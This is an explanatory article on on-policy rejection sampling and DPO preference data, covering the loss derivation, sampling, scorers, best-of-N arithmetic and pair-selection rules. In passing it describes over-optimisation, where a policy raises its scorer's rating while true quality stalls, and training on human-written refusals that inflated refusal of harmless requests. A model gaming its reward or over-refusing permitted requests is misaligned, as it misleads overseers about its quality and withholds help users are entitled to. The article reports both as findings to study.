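# On-policy rejection sampling for preference data and its effect on alignment stability

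## Preference training, on-policy data and the meanings of stability

On-policy rejection sampling makes training data for a language model from the model's own answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a scorer ranks them, and a better and a worse answer become a training pair. Developers use such pairs for alignment, the stage of training that brings a model's behaviour closer to what people want. They can also build pairs from answers written by people or by another model.

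The central claim about on-policy rejection sampling is that preference pairs drawn from the model in training make alignment more stable than pairs that people or other models wrote. The main counterclaim is that the quality and variety of the answers matter more than who wrote them, so outside answers work better for some models at some points in training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, found both patterns with one experimental design. A model's own answers were about three times as effective as a fixed outside dataset for Llama-3, but only 0.4 times as effective for Zephyr, another open model. Whether such a result bears on stability depends on the definition of stability, and researchers use the word in at least four senses.

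### From imitation to comparison

A language model with parameters $\theta$ defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The probability of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, and alignment researchers use the same word for the language model being trained.

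Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, the developer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make those responses more probable. The model gets no examples of responses to avoid. SFT also treats the one response in the dataset as the target, although open-ended writing seldom has a single best answer, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Index SLM Technical Report*, which describes small models built at the Chinese video company Bilibili.

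Comparisons ask for less. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled chosen ($y_w$, for "winning") and one labelled rejected ($y_l$, for "losing"). To learn from such labels, a developer needs some assumption about how they arise, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

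$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Developers don't observe $r$ directly, but they can fit a reward model to a set of labelled comparisons by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Because each response gets only one score, the scores cannot represent a group of labellers who mostly prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

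### The objective and its solution

Given a reward, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses score highly. Pursued without restraint, that goal goes wrong, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of response it learned from, and an unrestrained policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from which preference training starts:

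$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy drifts from the reference. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this drift.

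This objective has an exact solution. Divide it by $\beta$, gather the terms under one logarithm, and what remains is a constant minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular distribution. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is that distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

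The ideal policy's probability for each response is proportional to the reference model's probability multiplied by the exponential of reward over $\beta$. Dividing by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all responses, makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a dull one with reference probability 0.9 and a good one with 0.1, and the good one's reward is higher by 1. The ideal policy gives the good response a probability of 23% when $\beta = 1$, 45% when $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.9% when $\beta = 0.1$.

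A response with zero reference probability would stay at zero whatever its reward, and a very rare one needs a large reward or a small $\beta$ to become likely. In an early paper supporting on-policy data, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) find that sampling from the policy during training generally helps when the reference model rarely produces the best responses. When those responses are already likely, plain supervised training on a fixed dataset can do well.

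### The DPO loss

The solution is easy to write and impossible to compute directly, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by generating responses, scoring them and nudging the policy towards the better ones, over and over. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, avoids it with algebra. Solve the equation above for the reward:

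$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, and write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The result is a loss that a developer can compute from a dataset $D$ of labelled pairs:

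$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The first log-ratio, $\log \rho_\theta(y_w)$, measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the policy than under the reference model. Multiplied by $\beta$, it is the policy's implicit reward for that response. The other log-ratio gives the implicit reward for the rejected response in the same way. The margin is the difference between the two rewards. The function $\sigma$ turns the margin into a predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen response, and the negative logarithm penalises the policy when that probability is low. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each training step then pushes the probability of the chosen response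 up and that of the rejected response down.

The value of $\beta$ determines how far training must shift the odds between the two responses. At 0.1, a common setting, a 73% prediction requires a shift by a factor of about 22,000. This shift is spread over responses of perhaps hundreds of tokens, so the average change per token can be small.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. This matters for stability because the loss can improve while the probability of the chosen response falls, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls faster. This is usually called likelihood displacement, and Lambert describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* as one of DPO's core issues. The lost probability can move to responses that appear in none of the preference pairs.

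The other feature is that the formula puts no restriction on who wrote $y_w$ and $y_l$. Authorship enters only through $D$, and $D$ decides a great deal. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out the policy that minimises the loss when chosen responses come from one distribution, $\pi_w$, and rejected responses come independently from another, $\pi_l$. It is proportional to

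$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

and this holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. A response gains probability if it is commoner among the chosen than among the rejected, for whatever reason. If people wrote all the chosen responses and a model wrote all the rejected ones, the ratio favours anything that marks human writing, good or bad.

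### Who wrote the responses, and when

"On-policy" and "online" mean different things, though many papers treat them as one idea. Data is on-policy if the model being trained wrote the responses, and off-policy if they came from another source. Training is online if new data arrives during training, and offline if the developer fixes the dataset beforehand. The survey *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) acknowledges that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition in this field. *BPO* (2024) treats on-policy learning as a special case of online learning, in which all the new data comes from the learning policy.

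Preference training can be offline and still use the model's own responses, as when a developer samples an SFT model once, labels the responses and then trains the model on them. It can also be online and off-policy, as when a developer gathers new comparisons every month from some other model. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 fell in between. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training with new annotations in each, but annotators compared responses from two different models, and only the most recent batches went into DPO.

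Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the strict definition in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, where training is on-policy at a given step if both responses in the pair are sampled from the policy as it stands at that step. Samples from the SFT model are therefore on-policy only for the first update, because that update changes the policy but not the samples. The paper distinguishes an initial gap between the data and the policy, which exists if another model wrote the data, from a gradual gap, which opens as the policy moves away from its starting point. As evidence of the initial gap, Guo and colleagues showed that GPT-2 Large assigned clearly higher probability to its own responses than to those of Google's PaLM 2-S, a newer and larger model. Sampling from the SFT model removes the initial gap, but addressing the gradual one requires fresh samples from the current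 policy.

Guo and colleagues drew new responses at every step, which takes a lot of compute. Most developers work in batches. They sample many responses from one checkpoint, train on them for many updates, and then either stop or sample again. For the bilingual models in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the Japanese project LLM-jp sampled from the SFT models once and ran DPO on the result. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that batched methods like the one they analyse are "only partially online". Tajwar and colleagues treat the number of updates per sample as a separate property, and observe a trade-off between drawing more samples and taking more training steps on those already drawn.

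"On-policy data" usually means responses sampled from the model being trained or from its checkpoint at the start of the current round. Some papers define it more broadly. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), which concerns models that read images, counts any response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability, so a fluent answer written by a human could qualify.

DPO uses off-policy data for convenience, not by design. The recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins by sampling both responses from the reference model. They used public datasets instead because new human labels cost money. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, they first fine-tuned on the dataset's chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the data.

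Many experiments change both which model wrote the responses and when they were generated. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared training on responses from the current policy with training on a fixed dataset, using the same loss for both. The online version did better, but this comparison does not show whether the benefit came from the policy writing its own responses or from the responses being generated during training. In the same paper, offline training improved when the fixed dataset contained responses close to what the starting policy would write. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from using the policy's own responses, or at least similar ones, even when no new data is generated during training.

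The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that preference training on fresh samples still depends on what the model generates, so it cannot by itself teach good behaviour that the model rarely produces.

### Rejection sampling and rejected responses

"Rejection sampling" has two meanings in this literature. The more common one is best-of-N selection, which means sampling N responses to a prompt, scoring them all and keeping the one with the highest score. In the version Lambert describes, the developer then fine-tunes the model on the selected responses with the ordinary SFT loss. To make preference pairs, the developer also keeps a lower-scoring response as the rejected one. Best-of-N can also be used without training, by giving a user the highest-scoring of several responses to their question.

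The term "rejection sampling" comes from computational statistics, where it refers to a more exact procedure. To sample from a distribution that is hard to draw from, one draws from an easier distribution and accepts each sample with a probability calculated so that the accepted samples follow the intended distribution. In alignment, the easier distribution is a model that can generate text, and the hard one is the ideal policy $\pi^*$. Best-of-N instead always selects the highest-scoring sample, so the distribution of selected samples depends on N and is not guaranteed to match $\pi^*$.

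A rejected response in a preference pair differs from one rejected during sampling. Both sampling procedures discard the responses they reject, but the rejected response in a pair stays in the dataset, and DPO lowers its probability. A response can pass the statistical test, then lose a comparison with another accepted response and become the "rejected" half of a pair.

### What "stable" can mean

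In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues called DPO stable because it avoids the delicate tuning that reinforcement learning needs. DPO as they described it does no sampling during training. Kim and colleagues report "stable, monotonic performance gains" for a version of DPO that generates new samples in every round. The two claims are compatible, but neither is evidence for the other.

The narrowest meaning of stability is a well-behaved training run. Assessing this involves tracking the loss, the separate probabilities of chosen and rejected responses, the KL divergence from the reference model, and the quality of sampled answers during training. The loss alone is not enough, since it can fall during likelihood displacement. In one run on summarising online posts, Guo and colleagues saw the win rate of offline DPO drop sharply at around step 3,500, while online DPO kept improving and overtook it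 after step 4,000. Evaluation with a second AI judge showed the same pattern.

Stability across rounds means that gains last as the model repeatedly samples, trains and samples again. A smooth training run can still leave the model in a worse position for the next one, so stability across rounds is measured by scoring the model after each round. The score should come from a judge that did not select the preference pairs, because a policy can learn to raise its selection score while true quality stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimisation. Tang and colleagues found that quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model, with both online and offline data, though the online version peaked higher. Pan and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that relying too much on on-policy data can itself destabilise training, which is the reverse of the central claim.

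Stability can also refer to what the model learned. A model is robust if it learned the intended behaviour and fragile if it learned a surface cue that happened to accompany that behaviour in the training pairs. Tests for this present the cue without the conditions that call for the behaviour, for example in harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Li and colleagues compared human-written refusals with the SFT model's own refusals as the chosen responses in safety training. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, meaning that the model assigned the text low probability, and training on them inflated the refusal rate. Training on the model's own refusals taught it to decline unsafe requests without that side effect. However, on-policy data does not generally prevent a model from learning cues. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, online DPO produced much longer answers, and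 judges tend to favour length. Its answers still won when the researchers compared responses of similar length, so length did not explain the whole gain.

Last, a stable model keeps the abilities it had before preference training. This can be measured by testing knowledge, mathematics or other skills outside the preference data before and after training. Li and colleagues also attributed catastrophic forgetting, a severe loss of such abilities, to human-written refusals. But *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found no catastrophic forgetting when it trained the model EuroLLM-9B on another model's responses, although most of the improvement disappeared. Gains were at most 1.7 points, and results were often flat or slightly negative. The findings on forgetting may differ because another model's text is closer to what a language model would write than a person's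 text is, or because refusals are a special case.

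## Generating several responses to each prompt and scoring them

To build on-policy preference data, a developer has to choose the prompts, how many answers to sample for each, how random the sampling should be, and which scorer to use. These choices limit what the model can learn from preference training. For example, if all the answers to a prompt are equally good, no pair of them gives a useful comparison.

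### Prompts and the number of samples

Developers often reuse prompts from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) drew most of their prompts at random from the SFT datasets and added one new source, a set of safety-related instructions.

A prompt is most useful when the model sometimes answers it well and sometimes badly. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and the model is right with probability $p$. Five independent samples include at least one right and one wrong answer with probability $1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$. That is 94% when $p$ is 0.5, 67% when it is 0.8 and 23% when it is 0.95. Very hard prompts, like very easy ones, rarely produce both right and wrong answers. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) estimates difficulty from the mean reward of several sampled responses, and finds that the resulting ranking of prompts partly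 carries over between models.

Prompts should also resemble those in the scorer's training data, because a reward model is reliable only on similar data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured the calibration of Anthropic's reward models, meaning how well a difference in score predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring response. On new comparisons from the same source as the training data, a reward model trained on helpfulness was very well calibrated, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident. The researchers trusted the scores only on comparisons like these. A reward model trained on casual English conversation will still give precise-looking scores to answers about Japanese tax law, but no evidence supports those scores.

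Each prompt needs at least two responses. *Ultra-DPO* (2026) describes online DPO as sampling two responses from the current policy and having a judge, often a reward model, pick the better one. Many developers sample more. *From SFT to RL* (2026), which trains models to find security flaws in code, uses eight. *WildReward* (2026), which tests a reward model built from real user conversations, uses four when it samples in advance and eight when it samples during training, so its offline and online settings differ in sample count as well as in how fresh the data is. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* cites earlier work in which five samples were enough for significant gains.

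The number of responses need not be the same for every prompt. *BEACON* (2025) compares a fixed 16 samples with a rule that starts with three and adds one at a time until another isn't worth the compute or the total reaches 16. The average number of samples under this rule tended to fall in later rounds of DPO.

### Temperature, truncation and duplicates

The sampling temperature $T$ controls how randomly the model picks each token, by raising each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. At $T=1$ the model's distribution is unchanged, and lower temperatures favour the more likely tokens. If one token has a probability of 80% and its only alternative has 20%, lowering the temperature to $T=0.7$ raises the first to 88%. Over hundreds of tokens, such shifts make the samples much more alike.

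At each step, top-p truncation samples only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Excluding unlikely tokens prevents a bad one from ruining a long answer.

Temperature and top-p truncation both change the distribution that the samples come from, so strictly on-policy sampling requires a temperature of 1 and no truncation. Liu and colleagues came close, with a temperature of 1.0 and top-p of 0.95. *Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral AI's report on its small models, uses a temperature of 0.7, so its pairs come from a sharpened version of the current policy. Bai and colleagues found that people preferred their trained models' responses without top-p truncation, presumably because the models had trained without it.

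Sampling at a lower temperature produces more duplicate responses. If the chosen and rejected responses are identical, the margin in the DPO loss is zero whatever the model's parameters are, so the gradient is also zero and training on the pair has no effect.

Near-duplicates usually have unreliable labels, because two paraphrases have nearly the same quality. With a reward difference of 0.1, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. The terms for a shared opening also cancel, so the pair can train the model only from the first differing token onwards. This is harmless if the label is reliable, as it can be when two solutions differ in one digit. A check of the final answer can then label the pair correctly, and the contrast falls exactly on the mistake.

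When responses get equal scores, a developer has no basis for labeling one as preferred, even if the texts differ. *BEACON* drops a prompt from the current round if all its responses get the same score.

### Pointwise reward models

A pointwise reward model scores one response at a time, so ranking N responses takes N evaluations, and the same scores work for any pairing. *DDO-RM* (2026) notes this advantage but acknowledges that such models are noisy and learn only from comparisons. They learn from comparisons because people find absolute quality hard to judge. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) gives the example of a summary, whose quality depends on coherence, faithfulness and conciseness. For narrower properties such as toxicity, a classifier can supply the score.

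These models tend to be less accurate at comparing high-scoring responses, which is where best-of-N most depends on their accuracy. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models picked the human favourite less often when both responses in a pair scored highly. They gave three reasons: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contains fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores.

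Fluent errors can also mislead a reward model. In one test, a user asked how US presidential elections work. One answer admitted to not knowing, while the other was confident and detailed but said there were 270 electors and that 250 were needed to win, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong answer. Bai and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people wrote the example, while the reward model had trained only on text from language models. If so, a reward model may score samples from the model being trained more reliably than outside text. This supports using on-policy data, but only when that model writes like the ones that produced the reward model's training data.

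### Pairwise ranking models

A pairwise ranking model takes two responses as input and predicts which one people would prefer. It can compare details directly, but comparing every pair among $N$ responses takes $N(N-1)/2$ evaluations, or 28 for eight responses. Typically, errors occur because the prediction can change when the responses swap places, or because the predictions for three responses can form a cycle with no winner.

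Mistral AI avoids both the cost and the cycles by drawing only two responses per prompt. Its ranking model outputs a probability $p$ that the first response is better, and the developers adjusted the model's temperature to calibrate these probabilities. They then used $p$ in training instead of naming a winner. With $m$ for the margin between the first response and the second, a loss of this kind has the form

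$$-\,p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(-m)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$. At $p = 0.5$ the best margin is zero, so the loss does not push the policy to separate two nearly tied responses. At $p = 0.9$ the loss trains the policy to clearly prefer one response, but penalises it if $\sigma(m)$ rises above the ranking model's probability of 0.9.

Mistral AI also added a rule that any response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. The developers found online training particularly important for removing such faults. Human-written data contains no endless loops, so a model can't learn from it to avoid them, but sampling from the model includes its own faults in the training data. *Ministral 3* reports that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than either SFT or offline DPO, but gives no figures for this. Applying online DPO to the reasoning models substantially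 improved the 14-billion- and 8-billion-parameter versions on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter version did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, though it did better in the company's own human evaluations.

### Language-model judges

A general-purpose language model can score the responses if its prompt includes a written list of criteria. The developer doesn't need a new reward model and can change the criteria by editing the prompt. However, the model's biases affect the scores, often favoring longer answers, and whole-number scores produce many ties.

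LLM-jp-4 shows how developers work around these problems. Liu and colleagues built separate datasets for an 8-billion- and a 32-billion-parameter model, sampling four responses per prompt from the SFT version of each. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored the responses. For most prompts, it rated helpfulness from 1 to 10 based on usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. For the safety instructions, it used a different judging prompt and a scale from 1 to 5.

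The highest-scoring response became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring response the rejected one. When scores tied, the developers picked one chosen response and up to two rejected ones at random. They kept a helpfulness pair only if its best score was above 6 and the gap between its scores was at least 2, and a safety pair only if its best score was above 3 and the gap was at least 1. They also dropped any pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This removes large length differences, but it would not remove a consistent bias in which the chosen responses were 40% longer.

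The process produced 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger one. Less than 1% of each set came from the safety instructions, so almost all the data is about helpfulness. The number of pairs varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it answers. For the smaller model, one collection of Japanese mathematics problems produced 2,251 pairs at low effort, 1,200 at medium and 478 at high. With more reasoning, the model may have more often answered correctly all four times, which would leave no gap in the scores. The drop could also be because longer responses were more likely to exceed the 64,000-token limit, and the counts aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

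The judge in this recipe had earlier written most of the reasoning and answers in the SFT data, so a high score may partly reflect how closely a response resembles the judge's own style. The judge was also instructed to score mainly the final answer, while DPO trained on the whole response, including the reasoning. A chosen response could therefore contain poor reasoning that ended in a good answer.

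Liu and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.4, to grade the finished models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of pair selection in online DPO, also uses one language model to label pairs and another to evaluate the policy.

### Automatic checks of correct answers

When a question has a known answer, a program can compare each response with it. This check takes little compute, and the response's length and fluency don't affect it. However, it covers only the part of the response that the program can verify.

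*Q-Reflector* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this approach for a model that supervises software agents operating a phone. The model sees the screen before and after an action, states what the action should have achieved, explains whether it did, and ends with a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers had checked the correct verdict for each of their 880 training examples. They sampled five responses per example at a temperature of 0.8 and removed those that were duplicates, badly formatted or cut short by the length limit. The remaining responses could be used as chosen or rejected responses, depending on whether their verdict was correct.

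Each example could supply at most two rejected responses, each paired with a correct one. Examples without both a correct and an incorrect response supplied no pairs. The 880 examples produced 559 pairs, so at least 321 examples produced none.

The researchers acknowledge that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation. With only two possible verdicts, a guess is right half the time. When it is, DPO raises the probability of the whole response, including the faulty explanation. Checking a numerical answer has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because lucky guesses are rarer.

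The finished model judged 82.2% of 1,082 test cases correctly, up from 78.4% before the last two training stages. Those stages were reinforcement learning followed by DPO, so DPO's own contribution is unclear. Accuracy rose from 69% to 87% on successful actions but fell from 90% to 76% on unsuccessful ones. Much of the change therefore came from the model answering yes more often.

### The arithmetic of best-of-N

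The table gives the expected score of the best of N responses to one prompt, in standard deviations above the mean, assuming the scores are normally distributed. It also gives two other quantities, which are explained below.

| N | Expected best score | KL formula (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 89% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 94% |
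| 64 | 2.34 | 3.17 | 98% |

The returns from drawing more samples diminish quickly. Going from 8 samples to 64 takes eight times as much generation and raises the expected highest score by about 0.9 standard deviations. The expected lowest score is as far below the mean as the expected highest is above it, so the average gap between the best and worst of eight samples is about 2.8 standard deviations.

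These are gains in score, and the gains in quality are smaller if the scorer makes mistakes. If score and quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, the highest-scoring of 16 samples is on average 1.06 standard deviations above the mean in quality. The rest of the gain in score comes from selecting responses that the scorer overrates.

The KL column measures how far the distribution of selected responses is from the model's own. The usual formula follows from replacing each score with its rank $u$, the fraction of the model's responses that score lower. For a single random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N ranks has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density over selected responses:

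$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log (N u^{N-1})\big] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is in general only an upper bound, although many papers treat it as exact. The derivation assumes that ranks vary continuously, which is exactly true only if no single response has appreciable probability and no scores tie. With distinct scores, if no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. For 16 samples and a $\delta$ of one in a million, the error is below 0.0005 nats. The formula is therefore very accurate for long, varied answers.

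The KL formula can be badly wrong for short responses. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. Best-of-N selects the good answer with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. The true KL divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. The formula also overestimates the divergence when scores tie. If all the responses get the same score and one is chosen at random, the true divergence is zero because selection changes nothing.

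The last column is the chance that the selected response scores higher than one new sample from the same model. Among N + 1 independent samples, each is equally likely to be the best, so the new one beats all the others with probability $1/(N+1)$. The selected response therefore wins with probability $N/(N+1)$, which Beirami and colleagues show is an upper bound when responses can repeat. This calculation assumes that the scorer that selected the response also decides the winner.

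The formula describes only the selected responses, so even when the divergence is small, a model that trains on them for many steps can move much further from its starting point. The selected responses also do not follow the ideal policy $\pi^*$. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a randomised version of the selection and proves that its KL divergence from the ideal policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/N.

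### From Anthropic's assistant to current recipes

Bai and colleagues used best-of-N in 2022 to improve the responses that people compared. A 52-billion-parameter language model usually generated 16 candidates, and a reward model of the same size selected the best one to show to a worker. This stage produced 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. The workers made the final choice between responses, and their choices helped train better reward models.

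In 2023, Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 directly on the highest-scoring response to each prompt, according to Beirami and colleagues. Later recipes for DPO, such as those in *WildReward* and *LLM-jp-4*, also keep the lowest-scoring response.

Other developers have moved away from the model's own samples. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes open models from the Allen Institute for AI, argues that the value of a preference pair depends mainly on the difference in quality between its two responses. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Olmo 3 data includes 125,000 pairs in which the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. These pairs need no scorer because the larger model's response is always the chosen one. A GPT judge labeled another 125,000 pairs,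 and 10,000 cover longer conversations.

*Thomson* (2026) combines the two approaches. To change how an existing model handles politically contested topics, its developers used a model's original answer as the rejected response. The chosen response was either an expert's edit of that answer or a rewrite by three other models following a written set of principles, so it contained text that the original model did not write. A language-model judge then discarded rewrites that were out of date, evasive or vague.

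## Choosing which responses form the pair

Once a scorer has rated the responses to a prompt, the developer still has to decide which ones to compare. Suppose a model answers a prompt eight times and a reward model gives the answers these scores:

2.1, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, −0.4, −1.8

These eight answers make 28 possible pairs. Common pairing rules use anywhere from one of them to about half.

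### Three pairing rules

Best against worst pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest, so the response scoring 2.1 is chosen and the one scoring −1.8 is rejected. The gap is 3.9, and if the scores are right, a labeller has a 98% chance of agreeing under the Bradley–Terry model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses this rule. It does not use the other six responses, and it relies on the two most extreme scores, where a scorer's mistakes do the most harm.

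Best-against-random pairing uses the response that scored 2.1 as the chosen one and draws the rejected one at random from the other seven. The average score gap is 1.7, but one time in seven the rejected response is the one that scored 1.7. The gap is then only 0.4, and a labeller would agree with the label about 60% of the time.

The third rule keeps every pair with a large enough gap. In a method called RS-DPO, a pair with scores $r_i$ and $r_j$ enters the dataset if

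$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_i - r_j}{\tau}\right) > \eta, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad r_i - r_j > \tau \log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Here $\tau$ is a scaling constant, unrelated to the sampling temperature, and $\eta$ is the threshold. When $\tau = 1$, the left side of the first inequality is the Bradley–Terry probability, so $\eta = 0.85$ means that the reward model must give the better response at least an 85% chance of being preferred. This requires a reward gap above about 1.73, which nine of the 28 pairs have. The response at 2.1 is paired with those at 0.3, −0.4 and −1.8. The one at 1.7 is paired with −0.4 and −1.8, while 1.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 are each paired only with −1.8. Raising $\eta$ to 0.90 leaves six pairs, and lowering it to 0.80 gives twelve.

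The worst response is rejected in six of the nine pairs. The response that scored 0.3 is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so training pushes its probability in both directions. The rule also changes the mix of prompts, because prompts with widely spread scores supply many pairs and those with similar scores supply none.

If the scorer only marks answers right or wrong, every pair of a right and a wrong answer has the same score gap, so a threshold can't separate them. For their phone-agent model, Guo and colleagues took the first two wrong answers the model generated, without ranking them by difficulty. Limiting the pairs per prompt may be wise. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a small model to write sonnets. DPO improved on SFT by 0.28 points on a measure of text overlap when it used one pair for each of 65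 prompts, but with 325 pairs from 65 prompts it brought no gain and training became unstable. This is weak evidence because the gain in the first case was so small.

### RS-DPO and the gap threshold

The threshold rule comes from *RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024), a project at Amazon. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 9,000 conversations, then sampled 16 responses to each of 10,300 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They scored the responses with a public reward model from the Open Assistant project. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs per prompt, so there were more than 1.2 million candidate pairs. A threshold of 0.85 kept 32,640 of them, under 3%, which means real score gaps were much narrower than those in the eight-score example.

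GPT-4 judged the trained models on two benchmarks. The MT-Bench score is the average mark out of 10 over 80 two-turn questions. The AlpacaEval score is the share of the 300 questions used here on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to one from an older OpenAI model. The comparison included PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that samples and scores new responses throughout training.

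| Training after SFT | Pairs or examples | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.12 | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the best of 16 | 10,300 | 4.84 | 60.2% |
| PPO | 10,300 | 5.22 | 69.2% |
| DPO, pairs from the original dataset | 10,300 | 5.26 | 65.3% |
| DPO, best against random | 10,300 | 5.07 | 70.0% |
| DPO, best against worst | 10,300 | 5.34 | 72.5% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.90 | 12,795 | 5.44 | 73.8% |
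| RS-DPO, η = 0.85 | 32,640 | 5.49 | 74.2% |
| RS-DPO, η = 0.80 | 63,938 | 5.36 | 79.7% |

The model scored 7 points higher on AlpacaEval and 0.08 higher on MT-Bench when trained on best-against-worst pairs of its own responses than when trained on the same number of original pairs. Khaki and colleagues attribute the gain to both responses coming from the model being trained. However, the switch also replaced the original labels with a reward model's and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy data.

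The evidence for using a threshold rather than pairing the best response with the worst is weaker. The AlpacaEval results have standard errors of about 2.5 points, which is more than the difference between 72.5% and 74.2%. The 79.7% at the lowest threshold is more convincing, but that model was trained on six times as many pairs. When the researchers cut the RS-DPO dataset to 10,300 pairs, the model trained on it scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.34 for best-worst pairing.

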